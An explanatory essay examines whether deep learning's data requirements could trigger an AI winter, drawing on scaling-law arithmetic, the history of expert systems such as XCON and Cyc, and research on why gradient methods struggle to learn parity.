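# Deep learning's data requirements and the possibility of an AI winter

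## What exponential data needs and an AI winter mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) behind today's image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A deep learning system learns from a great many examples, such as photographs, sentences or recorded actions, as a training program adjusts it until its outputs fit them. Some researchers think this dependence on examples will stop progress. They think harder tasks require so many more examples that nobody could collect or pay for them. Investors and governments would then withdraw funding, as they did in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs that reasoned with rules from human specialists) collapsed.

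### How a network learns from examples

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, described deep learning as essentially a statistical technique for classifying patterns, based on sample data, using neural networks with several layers. In Martin Ford's interview *Stuart J. Russell* (2018), Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, explained how such a network classifies a photograph. The photograph enters the network as a list of pixel values. Each layer computes new values from the previous layer's, and the last layer has one output per category, such as "Dalmatian" or "bowl of cherries". The category with the highest value is the network's answer.

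At first these answers are little better than guesses. A person has labelled each photograph, and the training program adjusts the strengths of the connections between layers to move the output towards the right label. On the podcast Practical AI in 2020, Russell compared the network to a "giant tunable circuit" with billions of tiny volume controls. Training succeeds if the network also gives the right answers for photographs it was not trained on.

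Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learning method needs to reach a stated level of performance on a task. It depends on the method as much as on the task. Suppose ten switches control a lamp by an unknown rule. They have 2^10, or 1,024, possible settings. If any rule is possible, a learner can't infer anything about one setting from the results at others, so it must try most of them before it can predict the lamp reliably. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and thirty have about a billion. Now suppose the learner already knows that only one switch controls the lamp and the others do nothing. Each random trial rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so the learner needs only a handful of trials, and only one or two more for thirty switches than for ten.

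Russell said in a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker that nobody can learn reliably from one example without a great deal of prior knowledge (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI*, 2020).

### The argument in premises

An AI winter is a period of several years in which funding for AI research, commercial interest in it and its reputation all fall sharply. A purely data-driven method gets its abilities from training examples, with little knowledge or structure built in by people.

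1. Each step up in the difficulty of a task multiplies the number of examples needed, either by a constant factor (exponential growth) or by a factor that itself keeps rising (super-exponential growth).
2. Purely data-driven methods have no source of competence other than examples.
3. The supply of data, and of money to gather and process it, cannot grow that fast.
4. Progress on harder tasks therefore stalls.
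5. Funding collapses, and an AI winter follows.

Two cases test the premise about growing data needs: the parity problem, a puzzle in which changing any one relevant input reverses the answer, and image recognition, where common and rare objects require very different amounts of data. Driving and robotics are relevant to the second premise, about supply, because someone has to gather the examples in the physical world. Language models are relevant too, because they train on a finite stock of human writing. Mathematics and programming challenge this premise because a computer can mark a model's own attempts right or wrong, and the marked attempts become new training data. Expert systems are relevant to the last step, the one to an AI winter, because their market collapsed even though they learned nothing from data.

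Optimistic assessments also depend on the supply of data. In *Ten years after ImageNet*, Chawla, Nakov and colleagues judged supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) "effectively solved" for cognitive tasks, provided there is enough high-quality labelled data.

### Who has made the argument

According to Scientific American's *Springtime for AI*, the algorithms behind the failed hopes of the 1960s needed more data than anyone had at the time. That shortage eventually eased. Russell told Ford that the tools for machine perception dated from the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that large datasets, very large networks and modern hardware had finally made them work. This precedent suggests that a present shortage may not be permanent.

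Marcus included "data hungry" in his list of ten challenges for deep learning. Discussing that list, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) estimated that a model needs thousands of records to become good at classification and millions to match people.

Russell made this argument in several interviews between 2017 and 2020, usually starting with how many more examples machines need than people do. In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell (2017) said that people often learn a new kind of object from one or two examples, while current systems might need tens of thousands or millions. In February 2020 he told the Carnegie Council that a child learns what a giraffe is from one picture, whereas machines need thousands or millions of examples to learn a visual concept.

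Russell objected that for complicated tasks the examples do not exist. He told Ford that a system could not learn to build factories from billions of earlier factory projects, because "There is no such data", and that the approach would make no sense even if there were. Pinker made the same point about medicine, saying that a cure for cancer found this way would require some 60 million other diseases, each with its cure. Russell's broadest version of the objection, from the same conversation with Ford, was that "the universe just doesn't contain enough data" for a machine to learn a direct mapping from a lifetime of perception to the next action. Deep learning researchers, he said, seemed to expect that billions or trillions of examples would be enough to learn skills such as writing an email to ask for a job.

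This last claim comes nearest to an exponential law, since the number of possible histories multiplies with every second added to them. But Russell gave no formula for it, and none of these remarks includes a rate of growth. The contrast between one example and a million compares two learners on the same task. A growth law requires figures for the same learner on tasks of increasing difficulty. Russell gave only thousands to millions for the giraffe and billions or trillions for the job application. He didn't say how much harder the application is, so almost any curve would fit those two points. The exponential and super-exponential versions are therefore stricter than what he said, and they need their own evidence. His email example is also out of date, because there was enough data for language models to learn to write such letters, after training on trillions of words and parts of words.

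Russell was more explicit about the second premise. He said in 2017 that current systems start with little or no prior knowledge, which suits a learner that knows nothing, but that humans are in that position for perhaps the first five minutes of life. In 2020 he added that a network also lacks any knowledge of what it is supposed to predict. A child who asks what kind of animal this is already knows that its owner's name is irrelevant, but a network has to learn that from the examples.

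Russell did see "probably some truth" in the main reply to this argument. A network that has already learned many concepts has built up internal features, and these may make the next concept easier to learn. If so, the number of examples a task requires depends on what the network learned before, and the premise holds at most for a network that starts from nothing. Many working systems are also not purely data-driven. AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, combines a trained judgement of board positions with a conventional search through possible moves, and Russell described the leading self-driving cars as similar hybrids. A shortage of data could stop progress in purely data-driven systems without stopping it in hybrids. Russell expected perhaps another decade of progress without major new ideas, and then a stall if the field failed to bring back its older techniques.

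Russell presented an AI winter as a risk. In the December 2018 *Stuart Russell* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he worried about "similar disappointments" to those of the 1980s, but said that the reasoning methods of many expert systems were invalid, whereas deep learning is valid but limited in scope. He told *Practical AI* that the faith in bigger networks resembled an earlier faith in multiplying the number of rules by 500. More recently he has called AI a bubble, according to a second-hand summary, Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell Beyond AI Hype Breakthroughs*. Even if deep learning stops improving, a winter does not necessarily follow. The technology could still earn money, and investors care about returns, which depend on prices and usefulness as well as error rates.

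### Three claims about growth

People often confuse three relationships between data and results. Two describe how one system improves on one task as its training set grows. The third compares how much data tasks of different difficulty need to reach the same level of performance.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its computation. The usual form is a power law:

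error = c × n^(−a)

Here n is the number of examples, and c and a are constants that researchers estimate from measurements. Halving the error requires multiplying the data by 2^(1/a). If a is 0.5, as it is for the error in an average of independent measurements, that factor is 4. If a is 0.1, it is 1,024. Despite this difference, the data requirement is polynomial in 1/error in both cases, growing as the square of 1/error when a is 0.5 and as the tenth power when a is 0.1.

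In a log-linear trend, performance rises by equal steps each time the data is multiplied by a constant. With a gain of 10 percentage points per tenfold increase,

accuracy = p + 10 × log10(n)

where p is a constant. Going from 60% to 90% takes three tenfold increases, or 1,000 times the data. Measured in percentage points, this is exponential growth. It cannot go on indefinitely, because accuracy stops at 100%.

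The argument for an AI winter depends on the claim that the number of examples a task needs grows exponentially with its difficulty. If a task of difficulty d (for instance, the number of interacting variables in a rule) needs n = 10 × 2^d examples, it needs 10,240 at d = 10 and about 10.7 billion at d = 30, and every further unit of difficulty doubles the total. An example of super-exponential growth is the factorial d! (the product of all whole numbers up to d), where going from d − 1 to d multiplies the number of examples by d.

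| Relation | Price of one more step | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 0.5 | 4 times the data per halving of error | Error from 40% to 10%: 16 times the data |
| Power law, a = 0.1 | 1,024 times the data per halving of error | Error from 40% to 10%: about 1 million times the data |
| Log-linear trend | 10 times the data per 10 points | Accuracy from 60% to 90%: 1,000 times the data |
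| Exponential, n = 10 × 2^d | 2 times the data per unit of d | d from 10 to 30: from 10,240 to 10.7 billion examples |
| Super-exponential, n = d! | d times the data to reach d | d from 10 to 30: from 3.6 million to about 2.7 × 10^32 examples |

### How the measure of difficulty changes the claim

Whether a data requirement counts as exponential depends on the unit used to measure the problem. Under a power law with a = 0.5, the data requirement is quadratic in 1/error. If difficulty is measured in halvings of the error, the same requirement is exponential, because each further halving multiplies the data by 4. Reliability engineers count in nines (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%), as Russell did for self-driving cars in the Carnegie Council interview, and each added nine requires 100 times the data. In the lamp example, a learner with no knowledge of the rule needs a number of trials that is exponential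 in the number of switches but proportional to the number of settings.

The vertical axis has a similar effect. srconstantin (2017) pointed out in *Performance Trends in AI* that gains in raw accuracy must shrink as a system approaches 100%. Plotted as the negative logarithm of the error, results in the ImageNet image-recognition competition improved at a roughly steady rate from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived. The same results could therefore appear to show a slowdown when plotted as raw accuracy but not when plotted on the logarithmic scale. An interview with Russell's textbook co-author, *Peter Norvig, Google's Director of Research*, includes a similar remark that the exponential curves in forecasts of a technological singularity become straight lines on logarithmic paper.

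A power law can require more data than the log-linear trend above, even though the log-linear trend is the one described as "exponential". With a = 0.2, the power law requires about 1,000 times more data to go from 60% to 90% accuracy, as does the log-linear trend. Between those points the two curves never differ by much more than five percentage points, so a researcher with noisy measurements could easily mistake one for the other. They diverge beyond 90%, where reaching 99% takes about 8 times more data under the log-linear trend and 100,000 times more under the power law.

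A claim that data needs grow exponentially therefore means little unless we know how difficulty is measured and why equal steps on that measure matter. An extra nine of reliability in a car, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, is a good candidate for a step that matters, since safety depends directly on reliability.

Even if the need for data does grow exponentially with difficulty, progress stalls only if supply lags behind. If a task of difficulty d needs n = 10 × 2^d examples and the supply doubles every year, the hardest feasible task moves up by one unit of difficulty a year, and going from d = 10 to d = 30 takes 20 years. srconstantin judged that the return in games had been even better, with exponential growth in data and computing power producing exponential improvement in raw performance. If instead n = d!, going from 10 to 30 takes about 86 years at the same rate of doubling, and the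 step from 29 to 30 alone takes almost five. The argument for a stall therefore depends as much on the premise about supply as on the premise about need, and supply depends on how far test cars can drive, how much text people have written, and whether machines can produce usable examples of their own.

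## Expert systems and the AI winter of the late 1980s

Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems in the first half of the 1980s. The collapse of these systems can show whether a technology fails commercially when the input it depends on becomes too expensive, but not how many examples a learning system needs, because expert systems worked from hand-written rules.

### How a program reasons with rules

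Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, began building expert systems in the late 1960s, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Feigenbaum's Dendral proposed structures for chemical compounds from mass-spectrometer readings, and the later Mycin diagnosed blood infections. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) described a "middle road" in which a program works mainly from knowledge experts have put into words. Programs that reasoned from first principles took such small steps that the computers of the day were too slow to run them on practical problems.

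The best-known commercial expert system, R1, configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Buyers could choose from about 400 components, so most orders were unique. Somebody had to check each order for missing parts and work out where some 90 components would go. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this with ordinary programs. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote R1, a rule-based program that DEC later renamed XCON.

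McDermott, in *The Formative Years* (1981), described how it worked. A working memory holds the order and the configuration so far. An interpreter compares every rule with the working memory, picks one whose conditions hold, and carries out its actions. Those actions change the working memory, so different rules match on the next cycle. Here is one of McDermott's rules in simplified form:

> IF the current step is to put circuit boards into cabinet slots, and the next board connects several terminals, and that board has no space yet on the connector panel, and the cabinet has enough free slots of the right type, and the working memory holds the load and position of those slots,
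>
> THEN switch to checking connector-panel space for that board.

If an order includes such a board, an earlier rule selects the board and records the choice in working memory. All the conditions of the rule above then hold, and it changes the current step. The rules about connector-panel space now begin to match. The interpreter applies them one at a time until none matches, and then rules for another step apply. If two rules match at once and one uses all the other's data and more, the interpreter chooses the more specific rule, so exceptions override general cases.

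XCON took about 1,000 steps to configure a typical order, with three possible paths at each step on average. A program that tried every sequence would face 3^1000 of them, a number with 478 digits. XCON hardly had to search because its rules contained enough knowledge to pick the right next step. A few hundred rules were enough for simple orders.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the reasoning program, Emycin, which could be reused with rules from other fields. Each new field still needed its own rules, so specialists known as knowledge engineers interviewed an expert, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, they traced it back through the chain of rules and asked the expert what to change. Researchers called this slow transfer of knowledge the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Feigenbaum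 thought the task was manageable. According to Haigh, he insisted that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a capable professional.

The first version of XCON had about 250 rules, took three person-months to write and handled simple orders correctly. McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, and he noted with surprise that special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic task. The experts could not list the exceptions in advance and noticed a missing rule only when they saw a wrong configuration. For two parts of the job, they mistakenly swore that they had already given him everything relevant.

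Checking XCON's output was also slow. In late 1979 six experts examined its output for 50 orders, spending eight hours on the first, two on the second and about one on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes. If all six attended throughout, the review took almost 350 hours of expert time. DEC expected XCON to configure at least 90% of orders correctly soon afterwards, but between May and December 1980 factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. McDermott attributed this to XCON having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

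The rules also had to stay consistent with each other. A new rule can fire in an unforeseen situation and pre-empt an older one. The maximum number of pairs that could conflict grows with the square of the rule count, from about 31,000 with 250 rules to about 19 million with 6,200. XCON's programmers reduced the number of potential conflicts by grouping the rules by subtask, so that most pairs never competed. McDermott reported that in 1980 his team added two large new capabilities with almost no change to the existing rules.

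### How XCON grew

Four sources together give XCON's rule count over eight years. McDermott covers the period to the end of 1980. Stephen Polit, a DEC engineer, presented later figures at a 1983 symposium and published them in *R1 And Beyond*. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history and the weakest of the four, draws on a 1984 retrospective by Judith Bachant and McDermott. The last count comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987).

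| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The drop in the number of rules in 1980 shows that a rule count is only a rough measure of knowledge. McDermott's team rewrote the program in a newer version of its language, merging redundant rules and dropping unnecessary ones, and the new version did slightly more with a third fewer rules. Much of the growth over the next six months came from new tasks. About 100 of the added rules planned the floor layout of the cabinets, 100 dealt with customers' special requirements and 50 handled incomplete orders. Only about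 100 filled gaps that the problem reports had exposed.

The benefits were large, at least for DEC, which claimed that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Middlesex University's course notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put the savings from XCON alone at $25 million a year and report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. DEC had a commercial reason to quote a high figure because it was entering the AI software market.

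XCON also needed a lot of maintenance. Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of its 6,200 rules changed every year, and that it still performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, mainly to make maintenance easier. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC had first assigned XCON's maintenance to engineers who did not know its language, and they needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. The company later set up a 14-week course for maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

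According to Haigh, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems by 1989. Assuming each cost $150,000 a year, the total would have been about $9 million a year. That is well below either figure for the savings, so by this estimate XCON was expensive to maintain but still paid for itself.

### Exponential or merely expensive

XCON grew almost linearly, gaining about 840 rules a year between December 1980 and November 1983 and about 790 a year from then until mid-1987. Its annual growth rate fell from about 59% to about 19%. If it had continued to grow at 59% a year, it would have had about 18,000 rules by mid-1987.

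The number of components seems a better measure of difficulty than time, however, because DEC kept adding products. In September 1979 XCON had 750 rules and a database of 420 component descriptions. By November 1983, according to KubeDojo, it had 3,300 rules and 5,500 descriptions. The number of components had grown by a factor of 13 and the number of rules by only 4.4, so by this measure the need for rules grew more slowly than the difficulty. The descriptions also took work to collect, at eight to ten facts each, but that work grows in proportion to the number of components.

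Accuracy gives a third, much rougher measure. McDermott found that the problems reported in 1980 fell about evenly into five classes, two of which, mistakes in the input and mistaken complaints, were not XCON's fault. That leaves errors in roughly 24% of orders, compared with 2–5% in 1986. The error rate had fallen by a factor of 5 to 12, while the number of rules had risen by a factor of about 6 to 12. If this were a power law, its exponent would be near 1, so halving the error would take about twice as many rules. The errors were probably counted differently in the two years, and many of the added rules were for new products. Even so, these figures show nothing like exponential growth in rules per component or per unit of 1/error.

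Maintenance alone could have stopped XCON's growth. Suppose a team can write or revise 4,000 rules a year, and half of all existing rules need revision each year. With 2,000 rules, the team revises 1,000 and can add 3,000 new ones. With 8,000 rules, revision takes all of the team's time and growth stops. Doubling the team doubles this limit, so the staff needed grows only in proportion to the number of rules. A company with a fixed budget would still reach a limit, so a stall is not in itself evidence of an exponential law.

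The form in which XCON's knowledge was written was also partly responsible for its upkeep. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum et al., 1993) describes a system that AT&T built for telephone equipment. Some of AT&T's products changed by 40–50% a year, almost as fast as DEC's. But the AT&T system stored its knowledge as structured descriptions of the products, with automatic checks for contradictions, and its developers reported that maintenance was straightforward, though they were judging their own product, which was much younger than XCON. They had more trouble with the timing of product changes, which they could not control, because a configurator is of little use when it lags behind the catalogue.

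### Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense

XCON's rules covered one narrow job. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began in 1983 as an attempt to write down everyday knowledge in general. Lenat estimated that an encyclopedia's worth of it would take about 2,000 person-years to encode. He expected Cyc to then learn the rest by reading books and newspapers.

Haigh writes that the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an American industrial consortium set up in response to Japanese competition, gave Lenat over $500 million and 400 researchers. These figures may describe the whole consortium, because 400 people working on Cyc alone would have completed the 2,000 person-years of work in five years. Cyc moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules, almost 5,000 times as many as XCON had in 1987. Lenat's vision did not materialize, which Haigh suggests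 may be partly because a single consistent body of everyday knowledge proved impossible to build.

Cyc is stronger evidence than XCON for a stall caused by the input itself. Russell compared today's faith in larger networks to an earlier faith in multiplying rules by 500. Cyc went well beyond that factor without becoming the self-teaching system Lenat expected. But we can't infer a growth rate from its failure, because nobody knows how many rules would have been enough, or whether any number would. Each further rule might have brought the same small benefit, without Cyc ever reaching a point where it could begin to teach itself.

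### The boom and the collapse

XCON's reported savings helped start a wave of private investment. New companies sold expert-system software, consulting and programming languages. Two companies that grew out of MIT sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with processors designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. One founder, Peter Hart, recalled that a new company seemed to appear every week.

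Governments added to the boom. Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, which included work on computers that could communicate in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a national programme of expert systems to match it. Britain began its Alvey programme and Europe its ESPRIT programme. In 1983 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative and promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles. DARPA assumed that existing expert systems, language programs and computer vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved.

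At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, a panel discussed "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case five years ahead, though he called it unlikely. In this scenario, Strategic Computing would fail, the Fifth Generation would lead nowhere, every startup would go under, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", by analogy with nuclear winter.

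The market for Lisp machines began to fall in 1987, as general-purpose workstations became able to run Lisp well at a lower price. At the end of that year, DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle, the flagship project of Strategic Computing, and later moved its computing research towards high-performance numerical work. The Fifth Generation project ended in the early 1990s without displacing conventional computers. Most companies that had bought expert-system software found they lacked the skills to use it well, and the market for it shrank.

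Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell to its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Research grants became harder to get, although universities went on teaching AI. Many of the techniques survived under other names. For example, companies continued to automate decisions with rules in the 1990s but called the practice business logic, so part of the collapse was in the use of the AI label. In South Korea, by contrast, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

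Haigh argues that this was the only real AI winter. Popular histories usually include an earlier one in the 1970s, but he considers that decade a time of steady growth for AI research, despite prominent critics. Some projects lost their funding, including the robot project at the Stanford Research Institute where Hart had worked. But there was almost no AI industry to collapse, and Haigh's count of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in English-language books rose throughout the decade.

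If he is right, forecasters have only one precedent for an AI winter, not the two they usually count. The failed hopes of the 1960s would also be evidence against the last step of the argument, because the methods of that time lacked the data they needed and the research community grew anyway.

### Why the market collapsed

Many customers gave up on expert systems because they were expensive to maintain. Companies had bought the software to replace scarce experts, but maintaining it required AI specialists, who were also scarce and whose wages the boom had pushed up. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which went on sale at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas in university and industrial laboratories, and startups with academic connections sold them. Unlike expert systems, databases became standard in almost every large company, probably because clerks fill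 a database during their normal work, whereas an expert system needs a specialist to write and revise each rule.

DEC could afford XCON partly because it had so many orders to configure. XCON processed 80,000 orders over six or seven years, or about 12,000 a year, so the claimed savings of $25 million a year come to about $2,000 per order. A manufacturer with equally complicated products but only 1,000 orders a year would save about $2 million a year and need almost as many rules. It would lose money with even 20 maintainers at the cost assumed for DEC's. XCON was still the most widely publicized application of AI in 1989, ten years after its first demonstration, which suggests that few tasks combined enough volume with enough stable, expressible knowledge. Configuration was one of them, and AT&T's configuration system was in service in 1993, well after the boom had ended.

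Cheaper general-purpose computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but they should have helped expert systems by making them cheaper to run. XCON had moved to one of DEC's ordinary VAX computers in 1980. The failure of the Lisp machine companies probably made the whole field look worse to investors, but it is weak evidence about the value of the programs.

A speculative bubble explains the breadth and timing of the collapse better than any of the technical problems. Governments had promised self-driving military vehicles and a national lead in computing, and no configuration program could justify those promises, however well it worked. DARPA wound down Strategic Computing even though its speech recognition research was progressing well, partly because of wider budget cuts under President Reagan. Upkeep probably mattered most after the public money and enthusiasm had gone. Ordinary sales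 might then have kept the industry going, as they did for databases, but too few customers found the systems worth maintaining.

### What the parallel with training data requires

The expert-system market could collapse even without an exponential law, if the cost of an input rose faster than the value it produced and investors had paid in advance for much more. A simple example shows how mild the growth can be. Suppose a manufacturer handles 10,000 orders a year and each wrong order costs $1,000. At an error rate of 20%, the upkeep of its rules costs $100,000 a year, and each halving of the error rate doubles both the number of rules and the cost of upkeep.

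| Reduction in error | Extra saving per year | Extra upkeep per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| 10% to 5% | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% to 2.5% | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The third step loses money even though the number of rules grows only in proportion to 1/error, but it would make a profit with twice as many orders. A warning about deep learning therefore needs evidence about both the cost of data and the value of better performance. That value does not always shrink with each improvement. A machine that can work without supervision may be worth far more than one that is slightly less reliable and needs a person to watch it.

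Training examples resemble rules in some respects. With both, rare cases take more work to cover than common ones, as McDermott found when the exceptions took twice as many rules as the basic task. Examples and rules also go out of date when the world changes. A learning system would have needed new examples to handle a new DEC product, just as XCON needed new rules.

But people can supply examples without being able to explain what they know. XCON's experts were bad at listing exceptions but good at spotting wrong configurations, which is the skill that labelling requires. Examples can also be a by-product of other work. For its speech recognition research, IBM trained a statistical model on text that included 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. By about 1992, according to Haigh, statistical methods had displaced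 hand-written rules in mainstream research on language processing. Language researchers had thus used training data to get around the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The disadvantage of examples is that each covers so little. An XCON rule applied to every order that met its conditions, whereas an example describes a single order, and the learner has to work out which other orders it resembles. A learning system may therefore need millions of examples where an expert would write a few thousand rules. In 1988, while the expert-system market was collapsing, researchers were already measuring how fast the number of examples a neural network needs rises as a task gets harder, which can't be determined from DEC's rule counts.

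## Parity and other rules with many interacting variables

The 1988 researchers chose a task called parity. A learner receives a row of bits, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether the number of ones is odd. In the harder version, only some of the bits count, and the learner isn't told which. Parity is a clean test of the premise about growing data needs because the number of bits that count is an obvious measure of its difficulty.

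### Why part of the input gives no hint

Suppose a learner must predict whether the sum of three independent bits is odd or even, and each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing that the first two bits are 1 and 0 doesn't help, because the sum is odd if the third bit is 0 and even if it is 1. However many bits are relevant, a learner who knows all but one of them still has only a 50% chance of being right. Partial information does help with the majority rule, where the learner predicts whether most of the bits are ones. With three bits, learning that the first is 1 raises the chance of a majority of ones from 50% to 75%.

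Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT made this difference precise in their book *Perceptrons* (1969). They considered rules that add up weighted features of the input and answer yes if the total passes a threshold. The order of a yes-or-no question is the smallest k for which such a rule can answer correctly on every input using features that each depend on at most k input bits. Majority has order 1, so Ahmad and Tesauro could use a network with no hidden units (units between input and output) for it. Parity of n bits has order n, the highest possible.

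To prove this by contradiction, suppose a weighted total could decide the parity of n bits even though none of its features depended on all n. Add up the totals for all inputs with an odd number of ones, and do the same for those with an even number. For each feature, flipping a bit it doesn't depend on pairs every odd input with an even one on which the feature has the same value, so the feature contributes equally to both sums. The two sums must then be equal. But if the rule were correct, every odd input would have a higher total than every even one, so the sums would differ.

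The perceptrons of the 1960s had one layer of adjustable weights on top of fixed features, so a perceptron for the parity of 30 bits needed a feature that depended on all 30. In the mid-1980s, backpropagation, which calculates how each weight in a network with hidden layers affects the error, allowed networks to learn such features during training. Minsky and Papert warned in the 1988 expanded edition of their book that success on small problems was weak evidence of how the method would scale to large ones.

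### How training time grew in 1988

In *Scaling Relationships in Back-propagation Learning*, Tesauro and Janssens (1988) measured how training time on parity grows with the number of inputs. Each network had n inputs, 2n hidden units and one output. They cycled through all 2^n possible inputs, adjusting the weights after each one, and stopped when every output was within 0.1 of the right answer. Training times varied by many orders of magnitude from run to run, so they made 10,000 runs for each combination of settings up to n = 5, and a few hundred for larger n. Some runs never finished, so they averaged training speeds instead of times.

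| Bits (n) | Possible inputs | Average training time (inputs presented) | Factor over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 95 | |
| 3 | 8 | 265 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 16 | 1,200 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 4,100 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 64 | 20,000 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 128 | 100,000 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 500,000 | 5.0 |

Tesauro and Janssens concluded that training time grows roughly as 4^n, or fourfold with each added bit. One factor of two comes from their design, because each bit doubles the number of possible inputs. The other comes from the number of passes through those inputs, which also about doubled. The factor in the last column tends to rise, as it would if growth were faster than exponential, but this is weak evidence because they did not tune the settings for seven and eight bits and thought those two training times were accurate only to within 50%.

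If training on n-bit parity takes about 5 × 4^n presentations, 12 bits need about 84 million and 30 bits about 6 × 10^18. A later computer could manage 84 million. Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma trained a network with one hidden layer on 12-bit parity, without outside guidance, and found that it had developed an internal checksum. Their success is compatible with an exponential law, under which a computer four times as fast can handle one more bit in the same time.

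Tesauro and Janssens recommended backpropagation only for questions of low order. But they measured training time for networks trained on every possible input, so their results do not show how many examples a network needs to predict new ones. A year earlier, Tesauro had varied the number of training patterns for 32-bit parity, but that network was also memorizing its patterns. Its training time followed a power law in the number of patterns for small sets and diverged at a critical size for larger ones.

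### Enough information, too much computation

A small number of examples contains enough information to identify a parity rule. Suppose the rule depends on 10 of 30 bits, which can be chosen in 30,045,015 ways. Each answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so at least 25 answers are needed (2^25 is about 33.6 million). Random examples do almost as well, because any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Each random example therefore eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates, and after 35 examples the chance that any wrong candidate survives is below 0.1%.

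A conventional program can also find the rule quickly. It treats each example as an equation in which the unknowns are 1 for bits that count and 0 for the rest. With three bits, suppose that the input 110 has the answer 1, 011 has the answer 1, and 111 has the answer 0. In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, these examples become

s1 + s2 = 1, s2 + s3 = 1, s1 + s2 + s3 = 0

The first and third equations give s3 = 1, the second then gives s2 = 0, and s1 must be 1. So the rule depends on the first and third bits. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs slightly more than 30 random examples for 30 bits, and its running time grows only as the cube of the number of bits.

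This method works only if the answers are correct. If 10% of them are wrong, a batch of 30 equations is free of errors 4% of the time, so a program can keep trying new batches until it finds one. But a batch of 300 is free of errors about once in 50 trillion attempts. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers believe noisy parity with k relevant bits out of n inherently requires a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and that cryptographers have built encryption schemes on that belief.

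Deep learning programs learn by adjusting their weights according to the gradient, a list of how a small change in each weight would affect the error, rather than by solving equations. They estimate the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. The computer scientist Michael Kearns had analysed learners of this general kind in his statistical-query model, in which a learner can obtain only averages over examples, such as how often bit 3 equals the answer, each with a small error.

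For parity, almost all of these averages are useless. If a learner guesses nine of the ten relevant bits correctly and one wrongly, its guess agrees with the answers exactly half the time, as would a completely wrong guess. Suppose the averages lie between −1 and 1 and are accurate to 0.01. Because different parity rules are uncorrelated, one question can then eliminate at most 10,000 candidates. With 50 relevant bits out of 100 there are about 10^29 candidates, so the learner needs at least 10^25 questions, although a little over 100 examples contain enough information to identify the rule. An average accurate to 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples to compute. More accurate averages eliminate more candidates per question but take proportionally more examples, so the learner processes roughly one example per candidate at any accuracy.

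Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, showed the same difficulty in the gradient. They chose a random subset of d bits and trained a network with 10d hidden units, easily enough to represent any parity rule. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as d rose, and at around 30 bits it was no better than guessing. They also proved that the variance of the gradient across the possible rules is at most a constant divided by 2^d. At 30 bits, the gradient is therefore almost the same whichever rule is correct, and a tiny error in it hides the difference. The bound applies to any network architecture, so a deeper or wider network does not solve the problem.

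Their proof does not rule out success with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which computes gradients from small batches. A suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity rule from gradients on individual inputs. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) pointed out this gap and showed that specially designed networks can do the reconstruction. In effect, though, the designers of such networks have built a different algorithm into them.

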